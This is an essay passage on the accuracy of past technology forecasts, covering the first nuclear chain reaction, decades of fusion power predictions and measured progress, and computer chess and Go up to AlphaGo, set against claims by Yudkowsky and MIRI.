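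A chain reaction was possible only if fission released spare neutrons. A physicist whom Szilard visited in Washington at the end of January 1939 recalled for Web of Stories that nobody knew then whether it did. Szilard wanted everyone to keep quiet about the possibility. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to pass this on to Fermi, who had just moved there. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, and Fermi told them there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. "Well, 10 per cent," said Fermi. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

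This conversation seems to be the source of Yudkowsky's statement that in 1939 Fermi voiced 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The 90% figure fairly reflects Fermi's estimate, but the wording makes him sound more certain than he was. He called the chain reaction a remote possibility and gave a number only when Rabi pressed him. He was also estimating the chance of two things together, before anyone had measured either. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* changes the question further, by having Rabi ask whether chain reactions were real at all. The story also comes only from Szilard, who told it two decades later and had been on the other side of the argument. In his account, they disagreed about whether the conservative course was to play the possibility down, as Fermi thought, or to assume the worst.

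Fermi took the idea seriously, whatever his exact words were. He had already raised the possibility of neutron emission at a conference in Washington, and he set up an experiment to look for it. Szilard meanwhile borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, about a month after the ten per cent estimate, he and his colleague Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after one afternoon's work. Fermi later told his student Herbert Anderson that other groups would have to separate the isotopes of uranium first, but "we'll make it work with ordinary uranium".

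Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said, a year after the first remark, that power from fission was fifty years off if it was possible at all. He admitted that he had not kept the citation, and none has turned up since. Such a remark would be hard to reconcile with the estimate Fermi's circle was using in the summer of 1940, that it would take about a year and $100,000 to find out whether the reaction would work. It is harder to rule out that Fermi said it about useful power rather than the reaction alone. But fifty years is also Wilbur Wright's figure, and the two stories may have been mixed up. The remark should not count as evidence unless someone finds a source for it.

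### Bohr's factory

Niels Bohr had a better reason for doubt. Early in 1939, he worked out that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. A bomb would therefore need separated uranium-235, and because isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, they could be separated only by their tiny difference in mass. Edward Teller remembered Bohr saying that nobody could do it without turning the whole country into a factory. By 1940, according to Smyth's chapter *Statement Of The Problem*, hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale.

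In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, estimated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. They got about a pound from published physics and a short calculation, without any new discovery. The real figure for a bare sphere is roughly a hundred pounds, but a large enough factory could produce even that. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

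The separation still looked hopeless. Smyth had suggested using magnets, but the American government's uranium committee had told him that this was impossible. By 6 December 1941 Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, could collect one microgram of uranium-235 an hour with a magnet. At that rate a kilogram would have taken more than 100,000 years. Less than four years later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It had built a huge plant full of machines that worked on Lawrence's principle, the kind of factory that Bohr had correctly said would be needed but had not expected anyone to build.

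### The measurements

Fermi and Szilard took the other route and used natural uranium. According to Reed, a slow neutron is more than 200 times as likely to split a nucleus of uranium-235 as to be captured by one of uranium-238, which makes up for the rarity of uranium-235. The neutrons have to slow down in some other material before they meet uranium again. Water absorbs too many of them. Szilard calculated in July 1939 that graphite was more promising, and he and Fermi decided to set lumps of uranium at regular intervals in a stack of graphite blocks, which they called a pile.

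For two years nobody could tell whether this would work. In a June memorandum, Szilard (1940) wrote that a chain reaction with unseparated uranium was not yet certain. Two months later George Pegram, who ran the work at Columbia, reported that the reaction was "not definitely proven" but "still further from being definitely disproven".

Fermi then found a way to measure k without building a full-sized pile. He put a source of neutrons at the bottom of a smaller one and recorded how quickly their number fell with height. He could use that rate to calculate k for an infinite pile of the same design. His team built about thirty of these test piles, first at Columbia and from spring 1942 at Chicago.

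| Date | Material in the test pile | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 | Smyth |
| Spring 1942 | Pressed lumps of oxide, dried by heating, no cans | 0.918 | Reed |
| From May 1942 | Oxide with less than 1% impurities | 0.98 | Smyth |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 | Smyth |
| Summer 1942 | A different oxide of uranium | 1.014 | Reed |
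| October 1942 | Oxide with some layers of uranium metal | 1.035 | Reed |
| November 1942 | Oxide lumps of other sizes, again with metal layers | 1.039 | Reed |

The sources differ on some details. Esposito and Pisanti date the first value above 1 to August and give it as 1.04, which is higher than Smyth's or Reed's figures for that summer. For the last test pile, which contained more metal, Smyth gives 1.07 and Reed about 1.09. But researchers finally had a measured quantity, and it was clearly rising towards a level at which everyone knew the reaction would work.

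Nobody could have drawn this graph in 1938, because until Hahn and Strassmann's discovery there was no material whose k was worth measuring. A trend can start only after someone makes the key discovery, so an observer who sees no trend before then has learned very little about when the problem will be solved. The steady trend for the aeroplane began only after the first powered flight, whereas the trend for the chain reaction began about a year before the first one was achieved, early enough to serve as a warning.

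The graph was still a poor guide at first. Suppose a forecaster in April 1942 had drawn a straight line through the first two values in the table, dating the first to October 1941. The line would have reached 1 in February 1943, seven months late. Reed takes the first value, 0.87, from a report of March 1942, and with that date the line would have reached 1 in June 1942, a month early.

The physicists had a list of reasons why k was too low, which was more useful than a trend line. They believed that the iron cans and the impurities in the oxide were each lowering k by a few per cent. Fermi gave every impurity a "danger coefficient" according to how strongly it absorbed neutrons. On 1 July 1942, before k had reached 1 in any pile, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, predicted that pure oxide and pure graphite with the air pumped out would give a k of 1.04 to 1.05. Smyth thought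 that the general theory of the slow reaction was almost completely understood by the end of 1941, and that only the numbers and the technology were in doubt.

Fermi's team began building the full-sized pile in a squash court on 16 November 1942. As it grew, they kept measuring the neutron activity near its centre, which would rise without limit as the pile approached the critical size. Because a curve that rises towards infinity is hard to read, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity. The result fell towards zero in nearly a straight line, which he could extend to find the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. By late November he knew that it would be the 56th. According to *The First Reactor*, he predicted the point "almost to the exact brick". On the afternoon of 2 December the pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt, with an effective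 k of 1.0006.

### Insiders and outsiders

The people with access to these measurements forecast well. In November 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Compton reported that, with all possible effort, bombs might be available in quantity within three or four years. Hiroshima was bombed three years and nine months later. On 20 December 1941 Compton set a target of 1 October 1942 for the chain reaction, and missed it by two months. His target for a pilot plant to make plutonium, another bomb material, was 1 October 1943, and one started up on 4 November. He chose those dates when the best measured k was 0.87 and, according to Smyth, nobody could be certain of getting it above 1.

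These were funded plans, which are easier to fulfil than forecasts about what other people will do. The estimate in the summer of 1940 was that it would take a year to find out whether the reaction would work. It took about two, partly because money was short. The first contract, for $40,000, began only that November. A year later the government had approved about $300,000 for all uranium research, while a single radar laboratory had several million, as Smyth points out.

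The supplement to If Anyone Builds It is right that Szilard could not have dated the bomb in 1939. The date depended on the purity of graphite, a British memorandum and a decision in Washington, none of which he could foresee. But in 1941 Compton's committee estimated a range of dates, and the bomb was ready within it. The committee made this forecast further ahead than the year or two that Yudkowsky allows for confident dates, though only its members and a few officials could judge whether to believe it.

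Until 1940 almost any physicist could have followed the subject in the journals. Szilard had tried to stop publication in February 1939, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published his own neutron measurements in March. In the spring of 1940 American editors began sending papers that might be sensitive to a voluntary censorship committee, and papers on fission soon stopped appearing. A careful outsider could have inferred from their absence that the work had become secret, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942, but most people had no reason to look. Goodyear made a square balloon to enclose the Chicago pile without learning its purpose. When the scientists left on 2 December, a guard asked Zinn whether something had happened inside.

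Secrecy misled experts as well. German physicists had started with the same published discoveries. In January 1941 Walther Bothe mismeasured the absorption of neutrons in graphite and concluded that graphite would not work, so the Germans turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. On 5 December 1941 the head of the German army's research told the institutes that the work was justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". The next day, in Washington, Vannevar Bush's committee gave Compton the job of building the pile. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister Albert Speer that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Fermi's team measured a k above 1 the following month.

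Heisenberg was right about Germany, which never achieved even a low-power chain reaction, though his advice helped make his forecast come true. But he wrongly assumed that what his own group could not do was also impossible for the Americans. The British were holding him in a country house near Cambridge when news of Hiroshima came over the radio in August 1945, and at first he did not believe it.

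## Fusion power

Nearly every forecast of fusion power whose date has passed was too early. Experts began making these forecasts in 1955, and nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026) points out that nobody has yet built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes. Writers on AI often discuss fusion alongside the Wright brothers. MIRI cites the fact that fusion has been "twenty years away" for fifty years as evidence that experts are much better at judging whether a technology is possible than at predicting when it will arrive.

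Unlike powered flight, fusion also had a measured quantity that improved for decades about as fast as computer chips. People still could not tell from it when a power plant would arrive.

### What a reactor has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, unlike fission, which splits heavy ones. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma must be hot and dense enough and stay together long enough, as Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California explained at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

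Physicists confine the fuel in two main ways. They can hold a thin plasma in a magnetic field for seconds or minutes, usually inside a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak. Or they can crush a tiny capsule of fuel with lasers, so it burns before it flies apart.

The usual measure of progress is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. In a tokamak, the confinement time is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the power needed to replace the heat that leaks out. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) calculates the triple product for ST40, a small privately built tokamak. Its plasma stored about 24.5 kilojoules under two megawatts of heating, which gives a confinement time of 0.012 seconds. It had 5.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre at a temperature of 9.6 keV, or about 110 million degrees, so its triple product was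 6.3 × 10¹⁸. A tokamak at about twice that temperature needs roughly 10²¹ for fusion to release as much energy as the heating supplies, so ST40 was short by a factor of about 160.

Scientific gain, Q, is the ratio of fusion energy to heating energy, and Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. A power plant needs a much higher Q, because it loses energy in making the heating beams and again in turning heat into electricity. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it may draw another 300 megawatts of electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026). ITER will have no turbines and will generate no electricity, but even turbines that converted 40% of its fusion heat would produce only 200 megawatts.

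A commercial plant must also make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature. It has to withstand years of neutron bombardment, run most of the time and sell electricity at a price people will pay. ITER is meant to provide only a proof of concept for tritium production, according to the project's slides (ITER, 2026).

### Forecasts since 1955

The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at the opening of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955 that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy" under control within two decades. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*, a review of Charles Seife's book *Sun in a Bottle*, quotes the prediction, which Scientific American called one of the conference's major surprises. Bhabha reasoned that no basic scientific knowledge showed controlled fusion to be impossible. That is a decent reason to expect it one day, but it doesn't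 help predict when. Vannevar Bush had made the opposite mistake ten years earlier, when he concluded that because nobody knew how to do something, it would not be done for a very long time.

At the next Geneva conference, in 1958, a reporter asked Bhabha how long it would take now. According to Modern Power Systems, he said "Twenty minus two", although three years had passed. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme, as hoping for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two". These are the quotations that survive, but they did not reflect the general view. Time's *Monster Conference* reported that nearly all the scientists at the conference thought practical fusion power was many years off.

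A mistaken claim had just given fusion researchers reason to be cautious. In January 1958 British physicists at Harwell announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine, was producing neutrons, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in the hot plasma. Newspapers celebrated, but other Harwell physicists then found that the neutrons' energies changed when the current ran the other way round the ring, which would not have happened in a uniformly hot gas. Instabilities had accelerated a small number of nuclei along the ring, and their collisions had produced the neutrons. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Seife argues that grand hopes push fusion researchers into announcements like this one. The reviewer objects that Seife concentrates on a few people and neglects the wider community, which seems fair, given what most of the delegates at Geneva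 thought.

Later forecasters allowed more time. In February 1968, David Rose expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. That would be between the early 1990s and 2003.

The most careful forecast was the *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, the American government's energy research agency. It estimated that reaching a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. With that money, the reactor could be running between 1993 and 2005, depending on how quickly the funds came and how well the work went. The case that the plan covered in detail had it running in 1998. In October 1980 President Carter signed an Act for a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort (Dean 2005, *Historical Perspective on the United States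 Fusion Program*), but the government never carried it out.

By then the joke that fusion is always 30 years away, or 20 or 50, was becoming a cliché. In a version told by a veteran of the field in Physics Today's *Fusion power’s future*, the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. He adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

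Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away against 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They collected estimates of the years remaining until either a first demonstration plant or commercial power, and fitted curves to them. For a demonstration plant, the curve rises from 19.3 years in 1992 to 29.2 in 2006, then falls to 17.8 in 2022. They conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating.

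Their numbers support the joke better than they admit. Thirty years of work brought the demonstration plant a year and a half closer by their own curve, and the straight-line trends they fitted are not statistically significant. About a dozen of their entries are versions of the joke. They count "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a 50-year forecast, and do the same with a book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away.

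The table is more useful for checking individual forecasts. In 2005, one writer gave 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, and in 2016 another thought commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away. Both were wrong. In 1989, a committee expected no large-scale commercial use before 2015 and probably none before 2030, which has held up so far.

### The triple product

By a common estimate, the best triple product in a tokamak doubled about every 1.8 years from around 1970 to the late 1990s, a 33,000-fold improvement in 27 years. This was slightly faster than the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and fusion researchers were proud of the comparison with Moore's Law. By 1996 they needed only a few more doublings to reach a plasma that would keep itself hot, and at the old rate those would have come in the early 2000s.

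They did not come. In Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, the tokamak record still belongs to TFTR, an American machine, for a result of 1996.

The trend had depended on building ever larger machines, because a bigger plasma holds its heat for longer. Governments paid for the last of these in the 1970s, when budgets were growing fast. In the United States, according to Dean, no major new "stepping stone" followed TFTR. The next machine, which became ITER, had to be so big that the Americans, Soviets, Europeans and Japanese agreed to design it together. Tokamaks made nothing that could be sold to pay for the next machine, whereas chip makers could use sales of each generation of chips to pay for the next.

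The triple product was also an imperfect measure of gain, which was itself only part of what a power plant needed. TFTR set its record with an exceptionally hot plasma, but JET, a European tokamak in England, reached a higher Q in 1997 with a lower triple product. A magnetically compressed plasma at Sandia National Laboratories has passed 10²¹, the rough figure for breakeven, but at 2.6 keV it was far too cold to break even. Holding heat longer can make up for a plasma's low density, but it can't make up for low temperature in the same way. In the best laser experiments, the triple product goes down as the energy output goes up, because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner.

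A forecaster's conclusion would therefore depend on which measure they plotted. JET released 59 megajoules of fusion energy in a single pulse in 2021 and 69 in 2023, both records. But its Q in those pulses was 0.33 and 0.37, roughly half its 1997 value. The operators were not trying for a high Q in the later pulses. It would be rash to infer from the lower Q that fusion was going backwards, or from the record energies that power plants were coming.

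The triple product improved predictably for about thirty years, so it met the first of Muehlhauser's two requirements for a forecast. It did not meet the second, because no value of the triple product would reliably lead to a power plant, whereas Fermi's factor k had a known value at which the chain reaction would run. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) warned in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that the conditions on density, temperature and time were "only one of many equally important factors" in whether any design would become commercially viable.

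Early calculations also left out some of the ways plasma behaves. In the 1960s John Nuckolls of Livermore, using a pencil and a one-dimensional computer model, estimated that a laser would need about 1,000 joules to ignite a capsule of fuel. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, remarked at the Council on Foreign Relations that "the world is very simple in 1D". Livermore eventually needed about two million joules.

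Some of the surprises helped. In 1982 physicists found that a plasma with enough heating can suddenly become less turbulent and hold its heat much better. They could not reliably predict how much heating this took until a team in Lausanne published a method in 2026, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026). So even the smooth part of the triple-product curve is partly due to an unplanned discovery.

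### Ignition at Livermore

Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. The can fills with X-rays, which blast away the surface of the fuel capsule inside and drive the rest inwards. The laboratory planned to get more fusion energy out than laser energy in by 2012, but for years it did not come close. On 8 August 2021 a shot produced 1.3 megajoules. That was 25 times the 2018 record and eight times the results from earlier in 2021, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022).

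The jump was so large because the helium nuclei that fusion produces heat the fuel around them, which then fuses faster. Below a certain point, the heat escapes too quickly for this to matter. Just above it, a small improvement in the capsule or the laser pulse increases the yield enormously. A forecaster extrapolating the yields up to 2018 would have had no hint of the jump.

A fusion shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) reached breakeven on 5 December 2022. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher 2023) describes that shot, and *Igniting the future*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, lists later ones.

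| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.1 | 1.5 | Kritcher |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.9 | 1.9 | IFPiLM |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 | IFPiLM |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 | IFPiLM |

None of these shots came close to producing useful power. According to Kritcher, the lasers drew more than 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity from the grid in December 2022, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. If the lasers drew the same amount in April 2025, the record shot returned between 2% and 3%. NIF's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons, and its lasers were not designed to be efficient. Since the record, staff have lowered the maximum laser energy to 1.9 megajoules as a precaution while they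 refurbish worn optics. A planned upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could give yields above 30 megajoules, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

### ITER, SPARC and the others in late 2026

Construction of ITER began in 2010, with first plasma due in 2018, eight years away. In 2016 the project's council moved the date to 2025, nine years away. In 2024 the managers dropped that target and set the start of research for 2034, ten years away. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the ones that matter for energy gain, are now due in 2039.

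Much of the delay came from ordinary manufacturing faults. Nuclear Engineering International describes cracks in the cooling pipes, about 23 kilometres of which had to be replaced, and six-storey steel sections that were misaligned by up to two centimetres. In a presentation on the new schedule, Alain Becoulet of ITER listed "unrealistic plans" among the reasons for it. Costs have also risen, and the European Union's share alone is now about €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*).

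ITER has done better since the change. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine sections almost six months early. The seventh went in on 25 and 26 November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two should follow by about the middle of 2027. The managers can apparently schedule the assembly of parts they already have, but it is harder to say whether the finished machine will work on time.

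SPARC, a much smaller tokamak in Massachusetts, may overtake it. Its builder, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, uses new superconducting magnets that give a stronger field, so the plasma can be smaller. According to the company, outside reviewers of the early design worried only about whether anyone could make the magnets. A large prototype magnet worked in 2021. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's own account from August, says SPARC will start operating "in coming months" and should pass Q = 1 comfortably, since the design aims for more than 10. In 2021 the company aimed to switch it on in 2025. The magnets are close to a key in the sense used here, and plotting the triple products of older tokamaks would not have predicted them.

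Other projects are at earlier stages. Britain has opened £138 million of tenders for STEP, a prototype power plant that it hopes to complete by 2040. France wants the technology for a European pilot plant to be ready by 2035. In its strategy of 2 December 2026, the European Commission aims to have rules and finance in place by 2034 but sets no target date for electricity. Pacific Fusion, a private company, broke ground on a research site in Albuquerque in August, according to the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories (NNSA, 2026).

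### The funding argument

Many fusion researchers reply that the forecasts were sound but the funding they depended on never came. One of those interviewed in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?* expects progress "in proportion to resources and funding". On this view, fusion required a certain amount of spending, which people misread as a certain number of years.

The reply works well for the 1976 plan. Its estimates implied that the American programme would cost about $36 billion in 1990 dollars, from its beginning to a working demonstration reactor. By 1990 the government had spent about $11 billion. The planners' forecast of a reactor in 1998 depended on money they did not get, so the reactor's absence doesn't show whether they judged the physics correctly.

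But anyone predicting a date in 1976 also had to predict the budget. Conn (1999) argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that outside events, often global ones, caused every major rise and fall in support for fusion, and that scientific success was never enough by itself. The 1980 Act, for instance, became law just as the energy crisis was ending, so a forecaster would have needed to foresee the price of oil.

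Bhabha and Bishop have less of an excuse. They attached no budget to their forecasts, and at the time nobody had shown that a tokamak could hold a hot plasma well. With more money, researchers would have built more machines like ZETA and perhaps discovered sooner that they were unstable.

The best evidence for separating underfunding from bad forecasting comes from projects that did get their money. ITER and NIF are the two largest, and both were very late. NIF reached breakeven ten years after its target, and ITER will start research sixteen years after its first plasma was due. Neither record proves that a better-funded programme would have failed in the 1980s. Both projects were hampered by having only one machine of its kind, and a better-funded programme could have built several and learned from each. Still, the delays make it hard to believe that the 1976 planners would have kept to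 their dates. A fairer test of the plan would compare what each billion dollars was supposed to achieve with what it did achieve, milestone by milestone.

Private investment may now partly test whether fusion has been slow because it was underfunded. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1 billion in the summer of 2026, on top of $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). If SPARC works and a power plant follows quickly, the underfunding explanation will be more plausible, although the new magnets will be part of the reason for the success. If SPARC passes breakeven and the plant still takes decades, then lack of money for plasma experiments was not the main obstacle. In March 2018, the company's chief executive, Robert Mumgaard, said it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years, which would be 2033,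 as quoted in Fabius Maximus' *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters’ fears* (2018).

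## Computer chess and Go: one game with a trend and one without

Computer scientists took up chess and Go partly because both games seemed to require intelligence. Claude Shannon, who wrote about computer chess in 1949, hoped it would "act as a wedge" for more important problems, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Both games have fixed rules, no luck and no hidden information, and both have professional players, so it is easy to tell when a machine has caught up. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world.

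Chess programs improved steadily as computers got faster. Go programs improved too, but for years faster computers hardly helped them, and the largest gains came from new methods.

### Ratings and search depth

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A player rated d points higher is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, which is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Players gain rating points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose them when they do worse. Programs can be rated on the same scale as people, so the gap between a program's rating and the world champion's shows how far the program still has to go. Fusion researchers had no such target, because no value of the triple product guaranteed a power plant. Chess ratings met both of Muehlhauser's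 requirements for a forecast.

They rose steadily because of the way chess programs choose moves. A program looks ahead through the possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on, and each step is called a ply. With about 38 legal moves in a typical position, looking twelve plies ahead means examining roughly 10¹⁹ positions. With a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes that move worse than one it has already considered. This cuts the total to about four billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue.

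With pruning, each extra ply takes about six times as much computing, and Hsu reports that it added between 200 and 300 rating points. If computers double in speed every two years, a program gains a ply about every five years, or between 38 and 57 points a year. This is close to the actual rate, which *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found was around fifty points a year for four decades. But Grace attributes only about half of that gain to hardware, based on very noisy estimates, so the calculation probably overstates the effect of faster computers alone.

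Chess had also needed a change of method. Until the late 1970s, most programmers tried to make their programs consider only the moves that a sensible person would. Then David Slate and Larry Atkins of Northwestern University had success with a program that considered every legal move. They thought it played like a keen tournament player rated 1400 to 1600, but when they ran it on a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. Hsu says that the older approach never really made progress. That is hard to reconcile with Grace's finding that ratings had risen smoothly since the 1960s. Hsu made his name with the newer approach and may be a little unfair to the older one.

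### The 1989 poll

The early optimists about chess were as wrong as the early optimists about flight. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. By 1989, though, forecasters could base their predictions on two decades of regular progress.

That year David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI reports the results, citing a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn. One participant named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never.

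Two-thirds of these specialists were therefore too pessimistic, but many of them may have been wrong by only a few years. Only eleven of the twenty-eight named 2010 or later, so the median answer was between 1998 and 2009 and could have been just a year late. More strikingly, people who worked on the same problem and had seen the same games gave dates up to 64 years apart. Kasparov was more certain than most of them. In 1989, after two leading grandmasters had lost to machines, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would one day be world champion, and he answered "Ridiculous!" (translated in *Chess and Computers*).

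Anyone who extended the trend in ratings did better. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did so in a 1990 book and got the year almost exactly right. A rough version of the calculation starts with Slate and Atkins's program, which played at about 1900 in the late 1970s, and the world champion, whom Hsu puts at about 2900 on the American scale. At fifty points a year, a program would close that gap in twenty years, in the late 1990s. This is partly hindsight, because the figure of fifty comes from data that run to 2013. Kurzweil is also the only extrapolator MIRI names, and people may remember his forecast because it came true. Still, extending the ratings gave the right decade, which twelve of the forty-three specialists got wrong.

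Deep Blue won the match in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. It had 480 custom-built chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It looked twelve plies ahead in every line and much further in some. Hsu thought it was probably no better than a middling amateur at judging any single position.

IBM's money probably brought Deep Blue's victory forward by only a few years. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior matched Deep Blue's level of play with a hundredth of the computing power. On ordinary computers, the rating of the best program rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump that AI Impacts found, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress, and it came when the testers introduced faster machines and a much stronger program at the same time.

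### Why the chess method failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position allows about 200 moves, so looking twelve plies ahead takes roughly 20,000 times as much computing as in chess, even with alpha-beta pruning. If computing power had been the only obstacle, a forecaster in 1997 could have treated Go as a larger version of chess and predicted a Go machine to match Deep Blue around 2026, because a 20,000-fold increase takes a little over fourteen doublings, at one every two years.

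The harder problem was judging who was ahead. A chess program can get a useful answer by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go the stones are all alike, and what matters is which will survive. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search up to a million positions to determine whether one group of stones would survive, and that a typical game could have more than ten such groups at once, each affecting its neighbours. Nobody knew how to write a quick formula for this, so there was little point in looking further ahead. From about 2000 to 2006, extra processing power had little effect on how well Go programs played, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

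In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, played three young trainee professionals with a head start of eleven stones and won two of the games. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the *New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He thought that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. That may well have been true, but he had no way to tell from the programs' weakness how many years they would need to beat humans. When the journalist who had interviewed him asked for his reaction in 2016, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," according to an article carried by the Deccan Herald.

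Hsu made a much better forecast in 2007, when he wrote that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. He expected it to work like Deep Blue, with better pruning, a way of reusing earlier calculations about groups of stones, and hardware a million times as fast. The date was right, but AlphaGo worked differently. Even if someone had correctly shown that Hsu's design would fail, they would have been wrong to conclude that no machine would win by 2017.

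### Random games

In the first new method, which programmers began using around 2005, the computer evaluated a move by playing random moves for both sides until the game ended, repeating this many times, and counting the wins. It did not have to judge positions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, give the example of a move that wins 73% of random games and is therefore better than one that wins 54%.

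Monte Carlo tree search, which became the standard version in 2006, repeats four steps. The program follows the most promising line in its tree of moves to the end, plays a random game from there, updates the win counts for every position along the line, and adds a new position to the tree. It spends most of its time on moves that have done well, but it also tries neglected ones in case they are better than they look. When time runs out, it chooses the move with the most wins, because a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is a safer choice than one with 7 in 10.

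Go programs could now use extra computing power, and they improved quickly. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap, though on a small 9×9 board. In 2013 Crazy Stone, given a four-stone head start, beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida on the full board.

Then progress slowed. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on Fuego, wrote that Go programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, but gave no date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and knew the problem as well as almost anyone, told Wired that year that this might take another ten years. Late in 2014, programmers started to try the neural networks that would solve the problem.

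### AlphaGo

DeepMind trained two kinds of neural network, which are programs that learn from examples. A policy network picked out a few promising moves in a position. It learned from games between people and then improved by playing against itself. A value network estimated which side would win from a position, the judgement that nobody had been able to write down. AlphaGo used both to guide a Monte Carlo tree search.

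In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the result in January and wrote that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, had expected it to take five to ten years. In Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, he said that nobody had worked out how to make a computer judge a position the way a player does. In a sense this was still true, because DeepMind's researchers had trained a network to judge positions without working out how people do it. People may therefore misjudge how long a machine will take to acquire an ability even when they are right that nobody knows how to program it.

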